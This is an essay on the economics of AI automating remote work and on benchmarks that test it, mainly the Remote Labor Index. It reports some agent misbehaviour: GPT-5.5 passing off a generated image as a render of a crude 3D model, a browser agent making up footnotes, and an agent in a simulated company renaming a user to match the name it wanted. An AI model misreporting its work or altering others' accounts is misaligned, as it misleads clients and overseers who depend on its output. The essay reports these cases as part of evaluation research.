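Multiplying remote work by a million instead of a hundred would raise output only to 1.91 times its old level, because the remote term is already very small at a hundred. If none of the displaced workers took in-person jobs, output could never exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its old level.

The table gives output as a multiple of its old level for other elasticities.

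| Elasticity (s) | Remote work × 10, half of displaced workers move | Remote work × 100, half move | Remote work × 100, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31 | 31 |

At s = 0.5, output depends heavily on whether displaced workers find in-person jobs and hardly at all on whether AI multiplies remote work by ten or a hundred. At s = 10, the reverse is true. The 31 in the bottom row is close to 34, which is 0.34 times 100, so it mostly reflects the assumption that remote work grows a hundredfold.

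If remote work is multiplied by 100 and half the workers move, remote work's share of income falls from 34% to less than 1% at s = 0.5, as happened in farming. At s = 4, it rises to 93%, a more extreme rise than the one in textiles.

A hundredfold increase in remote workers would also need a lot of chips. If 34% of the American workforce were remote workers, there would be about 53 million of them, so a hundredfold increase would mean more than five billion AI workers. Barnett assumes that each needs 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of Erdil's figure for a brain. The US would then need about 130 times the computing power of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024, or about 1,300 times with Erdil's figure. Barnett thought chip production could support ten billion such workers in the early 2030s. A tenfold increase would need fewer chips, so it would come sooner.

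Barnett plotted the results for elasticities of 0.5 and 10, with remote work growing by a factor of 100 to 1,000. He concluded that output would roughly double in the first case and grow more than tenfold in the second, which he considered more likely. Over ten years, a doubling is growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold increase about 26%.

His function leaves out buildings, machines and land. Workers receive about 60% of US output, and the jobs Dingel and Neiman classify as remote receive 46% of wages, so remote work's share of all output is closer to 28% than 34%. With that share, and if no displaced workers move to other jobs, the ceiling at s = 0.5 falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The function also assumes that a displaced clerk who moves to a warehouse job is as productive as the people already there, but the company may first need to buy more equipment, such as another forklift.

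### Evidence from the pandemic

Barnett infers a high elasticity of substitution between remote and in-person work from the events of 2020, when about a third of American workers suddenly began working remotely. If remote work were a bad substitute, output should have collapsed, but it did not.

Suppose 33 of every 100 workers had really switched from in-person to remote work, leaving 33 in person and 67 remote. According to the production function, output would have fallen by 33% at s = 0.5, by 20% at s = 1, by 6% at s = 4 and by 2% at s = 10. Barnett puts the actual fall between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020 at 9.2%, though his rounded figures of $20.9 trillion and $19.1 trillion give 8.6%. Millions of people also stopped working altogether, which may account for much of that fall.

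When he fitted the function to US data since 2008, he got an elasticity of 12.9. He advises taking this number with "a huge grain of salt", because the model isn't robust and uses data from only one country.

However, Barnett acknowledges that many of these people may already have been doing remote work in their offices. In that case, R and N barely changed, and the small fall in output provides almost no evidence about the elasticity between them. This interpretation must be mostly right, because office work done on a computer already counts as remote.

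Barnett replies that the choice between the readings doesn't matter, because if more work is remote, AI can take over more of it. This is only partly true, because at s = 0.5 with nobody moving, increasing the remote share from 34% to 50% raises the ceiling only from 1.5 to 2. The share would have to reach 90% for the ceiling to match the tenfold growth Barnett expects.

More detailed studies of the pandemic have the same limitation. Eberly, Haskel and Mizen (2021), in *"Potential Capital," Working From Home, and Economic Resilience*, estimated that if only work at the usual workplace had counted, output across seven rich countries would have fallen by about 23% in the second quarter of 2020, instead of the actual 13% or so. People's labour at home made up most of the difference, and their houses and equipment made up much of the rest. Using British data, they put the elasticity of substitution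 between working at home and at the workplace above 1. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences*, put it at about 5, although the published version (2024) describes home working as a complement to office work. Both elasticities are for *where* people work. A high value means that a clerk can do the accounts at home almost as well as in the office, but it doesn't show that more accounting can substitute for a delivery driver's work.

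### Evidence from skilled and unskilled workers

Barnett's second source is research on how easily skilled workers, usually those with a college education, replace unskilled ones. He cites a review of 72 studies containing 682 estimates, most of which fall between 1 and 3. The review found that journals had favoured low values and that the true figure was probably closer to 4.

That figure is less certain than it looks. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the review, found an average of 1.9 in the literature and corrected it downward, to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the US. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), corrected it upward, to 4, with a lower bound of 2. Remote work would follow the pattern of farming if s were 0.6, and that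 of textiles if s were 4.

The corrections have such large effects because researchers usually estimate 1/s, by measuring how much the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers narrows when skilled workers become more common. A modest drop in 1/s from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles the elasticity from 2 to 4. Measurement error tends to push estimates of 1/s towards zero, which makes the elasticity look too high. The two versions of the review reach opposite conclusions about the effect of selective publication. The earlier version found that it also makes the elasticity look too high, while the published version found that it makes the elasticity look too low, and that this bias more than offsets the one from measurement error.

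Even a settled figure would be only a rough proxy, because nurses and surgeons are skilled but work in person, and many call-centre staff have no degree but could work from anywhere. The studies also cover only ordinary changes in the number of graduates, while the formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however much the inputs change. In practice, a company that benefits from a second analyst may have no use for a hundredth.

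For a pessimistic lower bound, Barnett uses the elasticity of substitution between food and everything else people buy, about 0.5. Other goods are poor substitutes for food, since a better refrigerator does little for someone who is starving, and he doubts that in-person work could be harder to replace than food.

### The case for bottlenecks

Some economists use an even lower figure. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production depends on "weak links", the steps that limit the result however well the others go. Desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the idea to the O-ring theory of economic development, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed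 the space shuttle Challenger.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at everything a remote worker could do. They assume this work accounts for a third of output and everything else stays the same. For elasticities below 1, output is multiplied by:

> (1/(1 − share))^(s/(1 − s))

This is the upper limit of Barnett's function when nobody changes jobs. At s = 0.3, their preferred value, output rises by about 19%. It rises by 50% at s = 0.5 and more than triples at s = 0.75. Software is about 2% of the economy today, and the same formula implies that making it free and unlimited would add only 2% to output at s = 0.5.

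Jones and Tonetti have two main reasons for setting the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. First, studies of how easily machines replace labour almost always find elasticities below 1, and one review of them argues for an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti treat such figures as an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks, because companies can also respond by switching tasks from people to machines. Second, the share of US business income that goes to computers and related technology rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are now everywhere, which is similar to what happened in farming.

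The computer comparison is better evidence than the pandemic because it follows what happened as computing became enormously abundant. But it may overstate the bottleneck. Jones points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That decision is itself remote work, so an AI that could do any remote job would automate it along with the calculation. The remaining bottlenecks would be physical or personal work. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night.

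### Moving people and robots into the scarce work

However, the scarce work may not stay scarce. ITIF, a US think tank, argues in *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) that replacing workers raises productivity more than giving them AI helpers, because everyone whose job disappears can do other productive work.

In the production function, if s is below 1, output rises in proportion to in-person work once remote work is practically unlimited.

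| Who takes in-person jobs | In-person work (N) | Output at s = 0.3 | Output at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No displaced workers | 1.00 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Half of them | 1.26 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| All of them | 1.52 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

Moving half of the workers therefore raises the gain at s = 0.3 from about 20% to about 50%. This is much larger than Jones and Tonetti's result, but it leaves out the extra equipment the workers who move would need. Some would also have to retrain for years, and others would retire.

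Once everyone has moved to in-person work, only robots or better tools can increase the amount of it that gets done. If robots and people together did ten times as much in-person work as today, output at s = 0.5 would be 15 times its present level. The effect of automating remote work could therefore depend mainly on how quickly AI helps engineers build useful robots.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises Jones and Tonetti's model for having a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks, when companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers could grow much faster than the human population. However, digital workers would directly help with physical bottlenecks only if they had machines to control.

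*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches the more dramatic conclusion that a growing economy with AGI eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, after which output grows as fast as computing power. Work is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in the amount of that work or its value. Examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work such as hospitality, design or customer support is "supplementary", because the economy could keep growing without more of it. But the paper assumes that AI can also do physical work by controlling machines. If AI could do only remote work, it might take over much of science while construction and food production still held back growth.

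The remaining dispute is largely about speed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to slides Jones presented in May 2026. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation sooner.

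Most economists expect far less. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, they typically forecast growth of 3.5% a year. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, partly for reasons other than AI. This suggests that many displaced workers would not move into the scarce jobs. The surveyed experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

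Better evidence about the elasticity should appear as AI takes over more remote work. If s is below 1, the combined share of income going to remote workers and the AI that replaces them should fall as their output grows, and the share going to in-person work should rise. A lasting rise in the combined share would favour Barnett's view. Spending on data centres could obscure the pattern at first, because companies are paying for computing power they expect to use later.

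## Testing AI on remote tasks

Anyone testing AI on remote tasks has to choose the tasks, supply the tools, set limits and judge the output. Any of these choices can change the score as much as using a better model would.

The main example here is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which Mazeika and colleagues launched in October 2025. It compares AI's work on freelance projects with a professional's. Two other tests of paid computer work, OpenAI's GDPval and APEX-Agents, are designed differently and produce much higher scores.

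### Choosing the work

RLI began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues ruled out 21 of them, for example because the work needed physical labour, a team or regular contact with the client, or because it took a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They then advertised in the other 43 and paid freelancers an average of $41 for a piece of work they had already done. After checking 550 projects for missing files and unclear instructions, they kept 240, from 23 categories.

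The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, at an average price of $633. A few large commissions, some over 100 hours or $10,000, pull these averages up. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The ten public projects include a 3D model of earbuds with five short animations, which took 60 hours, and an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, which took 30.

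Some exclusions raise the score and others lower it. Tutoring, customer service and project management are missing, and an agent might do worse at these because they depend on dealing with people. But content writing is also missing, partly because AI could already do many of the projects, so including them would have revealed little. The automation rate is therefore a share of these 240 projects, not of all remote work.

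Testers can also have experts invent the tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares RLI with two tests made this way. For GDPval, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and had experts write 30 tasks for each. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to turn two field investigators' notes into a report on an insurance claim. APEX-Agents covers only investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Its developers used AI to help make the tasks harder, which keeps the test useful for longer but may make it less like ordinary work.

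A company can build a small test from its own records. The kitchen-equipment company might take 60 supplier disputes from last year and restore the inbox, ledger and delivery notes to how they looked on the morning each dispute arrived. Otherwise, the agent could read in later emails how the clerk settled the dispute. GDPval has a mild form of this problem, because about 5% of its tasks are written as if from a date that has now passed. For example, one asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can look up what happened.

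Sixty disputes would give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate. If it settled 80% of them correctly, its true rate could easily be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

### Files, tools and limits

An agent working on an RLI project receives the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. At launch, agents were told not to ask questions. A session on the test's own computer-use scaffold lasted an hour by default. Each project could use up to $30 of computing, and the average was $2.34.

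*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a mid-2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, describes a much more generous set-up than before. The Center, a research non-profit that runs RLI with the data company Scale AI, now gives agents up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications. Anthropic's models run in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding agents, with an added tool for looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The Center caps the budget for each project at $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that costs more to run.

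The new set-up also includes a second agent that plays a demanding client. It opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it finds nothing more to correct or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. The center found that the critic improved results but did not report by how much.

RLI and GDPval supply only the files that a task needs. APEX-Agents puts them in folders that also contain duplicates, unfinished work and other clients' documents. This is closer to office work, where people have to find the right document before they can use it. However, its agents have no web access, which most office workers have.

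### Judging the result

In RLI, three people compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. Each judge rates the AI's work as unacceptable to a reasonable client, acceptable and as good as the professional's, or better than the professional's, and the majority decides. The judges can't mark the AI down for flaws that the client tolerated in the professional's work. At launch, they had up to 20 minutes for each comparison but took only 11.4 on average, because most of the AI's work had glaring errors.

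The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the projects failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The audits are better evidence of the judges' reliability. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the judges had accepted, and two of them also judged work from 50 random projects and found no wrongful rejections. They expect agreement to fall as AI's work improves and its faults become harder to spot.

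Human judges are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace them with an agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center set the agent's strictness to match the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had passed 3.3% of the time, and then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
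| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge accepted 43 of the 240 projects (17.9%), while people accepted only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances were mistakes. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help developers see whether a new version is better than the last. But it would greatly overstate how much work AI can do.

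In one architecture project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model with no surface textures, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture and delivered it as a render of the 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes. Agents are still poor at operating such software, which is why GPT-5.5 could not do the work honestly and why an automated judge or the critic agent can miss the fake.

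APEX-Agents relies on an automated judge, but the judge's task is easier because it only checks whether an answer, usually text, contains the facts on a list. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable for work with definite answers, such as deciding whether leaked records count as personal data under European law. GDPval uses human experts, who compare two versions and either choose the better one or call a tie. OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, which agrees with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

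### The scores

The best agent at RLI's launch, a commercial product called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model or agent | Projects accepted, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.17% |
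| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |

The public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives no margins of error, but they can be calculated. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n projects is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Fable 5, which succeeded on 38 of 240 projects, it is 2.4 percentage points, and doubling it gives a margin of about 5 points either way. Fable 5 might therefore have scored anywhere from about 11% to 20% on another 240 projects of the same kind. Its lead of 18 projects over Opus 4.8 is unlikely to be luck, but Opus 4.8's lead of five over GPT-5.5 could be.

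Press reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, slightly higher than the 15.8% on the Center's current page. The higher figure appears in the newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July, and in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The Decoder's article explains that the testers had judged only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Thirty-five successes out of 218 projects gives 16.1%, and counting the 22 missing projects as failures would have lowered the score to 14.6%. The current 15.8% fits 38 successes out of all 240 projects.

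A count of projects doesn't measure their value. Manus succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, but the professionals had charged $1,720 for that work, 1.2% of the $143,991 they charged for the whole set. A definition of the milestone that weights work by pay would use the lower figure.

Fable 5 still led the leaderboard in late July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes better visual judgement in websites, games and renderings, which make up a good part of RLI. The 15.8% figure from mid-2026 is therefore probably too low for today's models.

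Scores on the other two tests are far higher:

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | Banking, consulting and corporate law |
| **Source of tasks** | Real commissions | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder |
| **Number of tasks** | 240 (10 public) | 1,320 (220 public) | 480 (all public) |
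| **Average human time** | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| **Judge** | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | AI, against a list of facts |
| **Top score** | 15.8% (mid-2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 75.5% (September 2026) |

GPT-5.2 Pro achieved the 74% on GDPval by winning 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tying 14%. OpenAI has released several generations of models since, so a newer model has very likely beaten that score. The best score on APEX-Agents in February was 30%, from Opus 4.6. By late September, *APEX Benchmarks*, the leaderboard run by the test's maker, Mercor, listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% (± 4.7 points). Mercor had released version 1.1 of the benchmark by then, so changes to the test may account for part of the rise.

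Mercor also has an accounting test in which agents work with accounting software, spreadsheets and PDFs, much as the imaginary clerk does. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 61.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%.

A model can earn much of the credit on a task without finishing it to a usable standard, so it would be wrong to conclude that AI can do three quarters of a banker's work but only a sixth of a designer's. On Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, a set of 122 tasks from 55 industries, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. The pass rate matters more to an employer, because someone has to find and fix the problems in the rest.

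Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The agents had to gather the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of these newer models, nor any of four others, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

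### Weak scaffolds

A poor scaffold makes a model look less capable than it is. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in RLI's first tests had an hour for projects that had taken people days, and the agents' computers lacked much of the software the work required. The computers ran Linux, which doesn't support Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents had to use free substitutes. Another scaffold strongly encouraged models to make videos with Google's Veo 3, which often garbled on-screen text. A model that might have animated the text correctly with code could fail because of Veo's mistakes.

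It is hard to tell how much of RLI's sixfold rise came from better scaffolds. As the models improved, the testers also raised time limits and budgets, installed more software and added the critic. Better scaffolds can't explain the whole rise, because Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after the testers had installed more software and allowed much more time. The cleanest way to separate the two effects would be to run an old model in the new set-up.

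Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5 in two scaffolds. It succeeded on four projects (1.7%) when it worked by typing commands and two (0.8%) when it controlled a desktop with mouse and keyboard, a difference of only two projects. Snorkel AI lists one Chinese model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in both Codex and Claude Code, where it passed 29.5% of tasks in each. The choice among good general-purpose scaffolds may sometimes matter little.

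APEX-Agents may also understate models' ability because its scaffold offers 79 tools, many of which repackage ordinary programming tools for editing documents and slides. Brand and Burnham suspect that models would do better with the original tools, which they can already use, than with a new set of commands and such a long list to manage.

A tester can read the record of the agent's actions to separate failures caused by the scaffold from the model's own mistakes, then fix the scaffold and rerun the task.

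### Tidy instructions

The instructions have the opposite effect. In RLI, the freelancer who did the project also supplied the brief, and reviewers made sure it contained everything needed to finish the job. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a first version they dislike. The kitchen-equipment company's clerk never receives a document listing every fact relevant to the missing fryers, and working out which facts matter is a large part of the task.

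None of the three tests allows conversation once the agent has started. The agent does not need to ask good questions, but it also does not get the help that a person would. A freelancer who uses the wrong shade of blue in a first draft can correct it the next day, but an agent that makes the same mistake fails the project. The lack of conversation might therefore lower some scores, even though a complete brief raises them.

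Tests in which an AI works alone on a prepared task also leave out the employer's policies, habits and other commitments. Brand and Burnham conclude that even top scores on these tests would show only that AI is a good assistant for separate tasks, not that it could fill a whole job.

Another risk is that developers can train on public tasks, deliberately or not. RLI keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, while anyone can download all of APEX-Agents. Mercor has added new questions to BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online. Opus 5.5 scored 88.5% on the original test but 60.5% on the extended one. The new questions may simply be harder, but a drop that large is a reason to prefer tests whose tasks cannot have been in the models' training data.

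### Long projects are no harder for AI

To test whether AI does better on shorter projects, the Center for AI Safety grouped RLI's projects by how long they had taken the professionals. The models' success rates did not fall as the projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly.

AI still can't do some tasks that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game. Yet it can finish in minutes other work that takes a person many hours, including digital art and programming. An animator may spend days adjusting small details, which makes the job long but doesn't make any step difficult for a machine.

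A project's length is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can do it. AI could learn to do the clerk's two-day reconciliation and still be unable to handle a five-minute call to an annoyed supplier. Forecasts based on time horizons assume that longer tasks are harder, so they may not carry over from programming to other remote work.

However, the evidence is still limited. Even Fable 5 succeeded on only 38 projects. If the projects fell into four equal groups by length, its success rate in each group would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate decline as projects get longer.

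Longer projects might also be harder for AI within each kind of work without lowering its overall success rate on long projects. Suppose an AI succeeds at 10% of short music projects and none of the long ones, and at 40% of short programming projects and 30% of the long ones. It does worse on longer projects of both kinds. But if nine in ten short projects are music and nine in ten long ones are programming, its overall success rate rises from 13% on short projects to 27% on long ones. With more successes to study, the Center could check whether this is happening.

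### When trying AI first pays

A client may gain from trying AI first even if it usually fails. Suppose an attempt costs C, a professional would charge H, and the AI succeeds with probability p. The client always pays for the attempt, and pays the professional as well if it fails:

> Expected cost = C + (1 − p) × H

This is less than H, the cost of going straight to the professional, only if p is greater than C/H. For a $600 project, close to RLI's average, an attempt that costs $150 has to succeed more than 25% of the time. If the attempt costs $50, the threshold is 8.3%.

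If Fable 5 used its full $150 limit on every project, the client would spend an average of $655 per project instead of $600, because its success rate is only 15.8%. The client would almost exactly break even with Opus 4.8, which has a $50 limit and a success rate of 8.33%, and would lose about $12 per project with GPT-5.5.

But $150 and $50 are caps, and the Center for AI Safety set them high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them. At $600 a project, Fable 5 would pay for itself if its attempts cost less than about $95 on average.

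The threshold depends heavily on the professional's price:

| Professional's price | Success rate needed at $50 an attempt | Success rate needed at $150 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (RLI's median) | 25% | 75% |
| $600 | 8.3% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 2.5% | 7.5% |

On the median project, none of these models would come close to breaking even at its cap. On a $2,000 project, Fable 5 would save the client about $166 on average if it succeeded as often as it does overall. RLI's finding on length makes that success rate more plausible, since projects that take people longer usually cost more. A client with a mix of work should therefore try AI first on expensive projects of a kind it is known to do well.

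If the client spends half an hour checking each attempt and values that time at $40 an hour, C rises by $20. The thresholds for a $600 project then rise to 11.7% and 28.3%, and Opus 4.8 no longer breaks even. The agents of 2025, at $2.34 an attempt, needed to succeed only 0.4% of the time without checking, and Manus easily did. Adding $20 for checking raises that threshold to 3.7%, which Manus did not reach.

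Half an hour may be too little time to check the work, because a client who tries AI first has no professional's version to compare it with, as RLI's judges did. Having another AI check the work would be cheaper, but the automated judge's record with GPT-5.5 suggests that most of the work it approved would be unacceptable. A client who passed that work on to customers could easily lose more than the price of the project.

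RLI has its own measure of savings, called "autoflation", which is more favourable to AI. Mazeika and colleagues take the cheapest successful method for each project, whether AI or human, and calculate how much less the whole set would cost. This ignores the money spent on failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects AI could do. Suppose AI attempts ten $600 projects at $100 each and succeeds at one. Autoflation is 8.3%, because one project costs $100 instead of $600. But a client who tried AI on all ten would spend $1,000 on the attempts and $5,400 on professionals for the other nine, which is 6.7% more than the original $6,000.

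The buyer's calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it counts a failed attempt as worthless. If a professional could build on each failed attempt and charge a tenth less, Fable 5 would break even on $600 projects at about $145 an attempt instead of $95, before the cost of checking. It would then nearly pay for itself even at its cap, although its success rate would still be only 15.8%.

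## Judging whether AI can replace a whole remote employee

An AI could do every task on the accounts clerk's list and still be a poor clerk, because the list leaves out much of what the employer pays for. For example, somebody has to notice the dispute about the twelve fryers before anyone can settle it.

The clerk's manager seldom gives complete instructions. "Sort out the fryer people" might mean getting a credit note or keeping a small supplier happy, and the clerk has to find out which. When an overdue payment, a payroll question and the bank statement need attention on the same morning, the clerk decides what can wait. In September, the clerk remembers that the manager agreed in March to let the bistro pay late. The manager expects to explain only once that large refunds need her approval. The clerk also warns the warehouse before holding back a payment that might delay a delivery, and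 tells the manager when the bank login stops working.

The clerk is also accountable for all this. If money goes missing, the clerk has to explain what happened and may lose the job. A company can switch an agent off, but it can't hold the agent to a contract or recover money from it, so some person or firm has to answer for what it does. AI could still reach the milestone, as long as the person responsible doesn't have to check everything the agent does.

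Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking as AI takes over individual tasks. Tests of individual tasks barely measure those skills.

### From task scores to jobs

Suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of task, and for each kind there is a 95% chance that a given AI can do it to the required standard. If these chances are independent, the probability that the AI can do all 20 is:

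> 0.95^20 = 0.36

An AI would need a success rate of about 96.6% on each kind of task to have an even chance of handling the whole job, and 99.7% to have a 95% chance.

Independence is a strong assumption, because tasks draw on the same abilities. Matching invoices, posting them and reconciling the bank statement all require reading documents accurately, so an AI that can do one can probably do the others. If the 20 kinds of task formed four groups of five, and the AI could do either all or none of each group, the probability would rise to 0.95^4, or 81%. If all 20 depended on a single ability, it would be 95%.

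The true figure can also be far below 36%. If each AI system failed at exactly one of the 20 kinds of task, and that one was equally likely to be any of them, a given system would have a 95% chance of being able to do any particular kind, but no system could do the whole job. Average scores can be the same in all these cases, so to tell them apart, testers have to give the same system all 20 kinds of task and record which ones it fails.

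An agent that gets 95% of invoices right has a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row right. People make mistakes too, and usually catch some of them, so for a repeated task like this, what matters to an employer is how many errors reach a supplier or the bank.

A second sum shows how much AI can change a job without replacing the person who does it. If AI takes over 80% of the clerk's hours, the clerk can use the remaining 20% to get through up to five times as much work:

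> 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

If the clerk has to check the AI's work, and checking takes another 10% of the original hours, output can rise to only about 3.3 times its original level. Even if the AI took over 95% of the hours and needed no checking, output could rise twentyfold and the company would still need a clerk.

The employer might need fewer clerks, though. If AI makes each clerk five times as productive and business doesn't grow, one clerk can do the work of five, so four could lose their jobs even though the AI can't do any of those jobs. AI can also eliminate jobs by making a product unnecessary. AI as Normal Technology cites Chegg, which sells homework help, and Stack Overflow, where programmers get answers to technical questions. Both companies laid off workers after demand for their services fell, though AI had not taken over those workers' duties. Neither kind of job loss shows that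 AI can replace an employee.

### Trying AI in the actual job

The most direct test is to give an agent somebody's real work. In February 2026, a staff writer at Epoch AI tried this with three of his own tasks, counting a task as done only if he would use the result. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, about as much effort as he normally puts into getting an AI to help him.

Claude Code quickly built a working web page for the economic model, but many of the page's predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and it lacked features such as a tool for comparing two scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data the writer supplied, then revised it twice in response to about forty comments. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and the writer concluded that it would be easier to start again.

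The agents did worst at publishing a finished article, a tedious task that takes him about two hours. Claude could not reliably copy the text from one website to another. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

He gave AI a 10% chance of managing the web page by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for the publishing. His dates for a 50% chance ranged from late 2027 for the web page to around the start of 2029 for the article. Epoch AI later tested models on 11 staff tasks and none met the group's standard for an employee, which suggests his caution about 2026 was reasonable.

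This design has an advantage over a benchmark because the person judging the work knows what it is for. But he also knew that an AI had done it, and he had deliberately picked tasks he expected to be difficult. Three tasks in an afternoon also can't show whether an agent would remember his preferences a month later.

A fuller trial for the accounts clerk's job could start with the agent working alongside the clerk for a month. It would see the same inbox and ledger and prepare every payment and email without sending any, so the manager could compare its choices with the clerk's. The company could then let it make payments of up to $500 alone, raise the limit gradually and record every time a person stepped in.

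At 400 invoices a month, the agent would process 2,400 in six months. If it made no serious errors, the company could be 95% confident that its true rate of serious errors was below about one in 800. Rare events need separate tests. A fraudster posing as a supplier with new bank details might appear only once in six months, so the company should stage several such attempts and try the same ones on its human clerks.

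### Simulating a company

A simulation lets testers create problems without risking anyone's money and repeat the same week with another model. In December 2024, Frank Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere released *TheAgentCompany*, a benchmark set in a fictional software firm. The agent uses the firm's own sites for code, documents, project planning and chat, and can message colleagues played by a language model. The benchmark has 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints so that an agent can earn partial credit.

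The best model at launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 42 tasks, or 24%. Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 30%. Claude completed 21 of the 69 software engineering tasks but only one of the 12 finance tasks and none of the 15 administrative ones. People would generally find the office work easier, but developers had put much more effort into training models to program.

Some of the failures were social. One agent that couldn't find the right person in the chat program renamed another user to match the name it was looking for. Another asked a colleague for help, learned who to speak to next, and stopped without contacting them.

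CRMArena-Pro, a benchmark Salesforce released in 2025, tests AI agents on a simulated company's sales and customer-service records. The leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when one message gave them everything they needed, but on only about 35% when the instructions were incomplete and they had to ask questions to get the rest.

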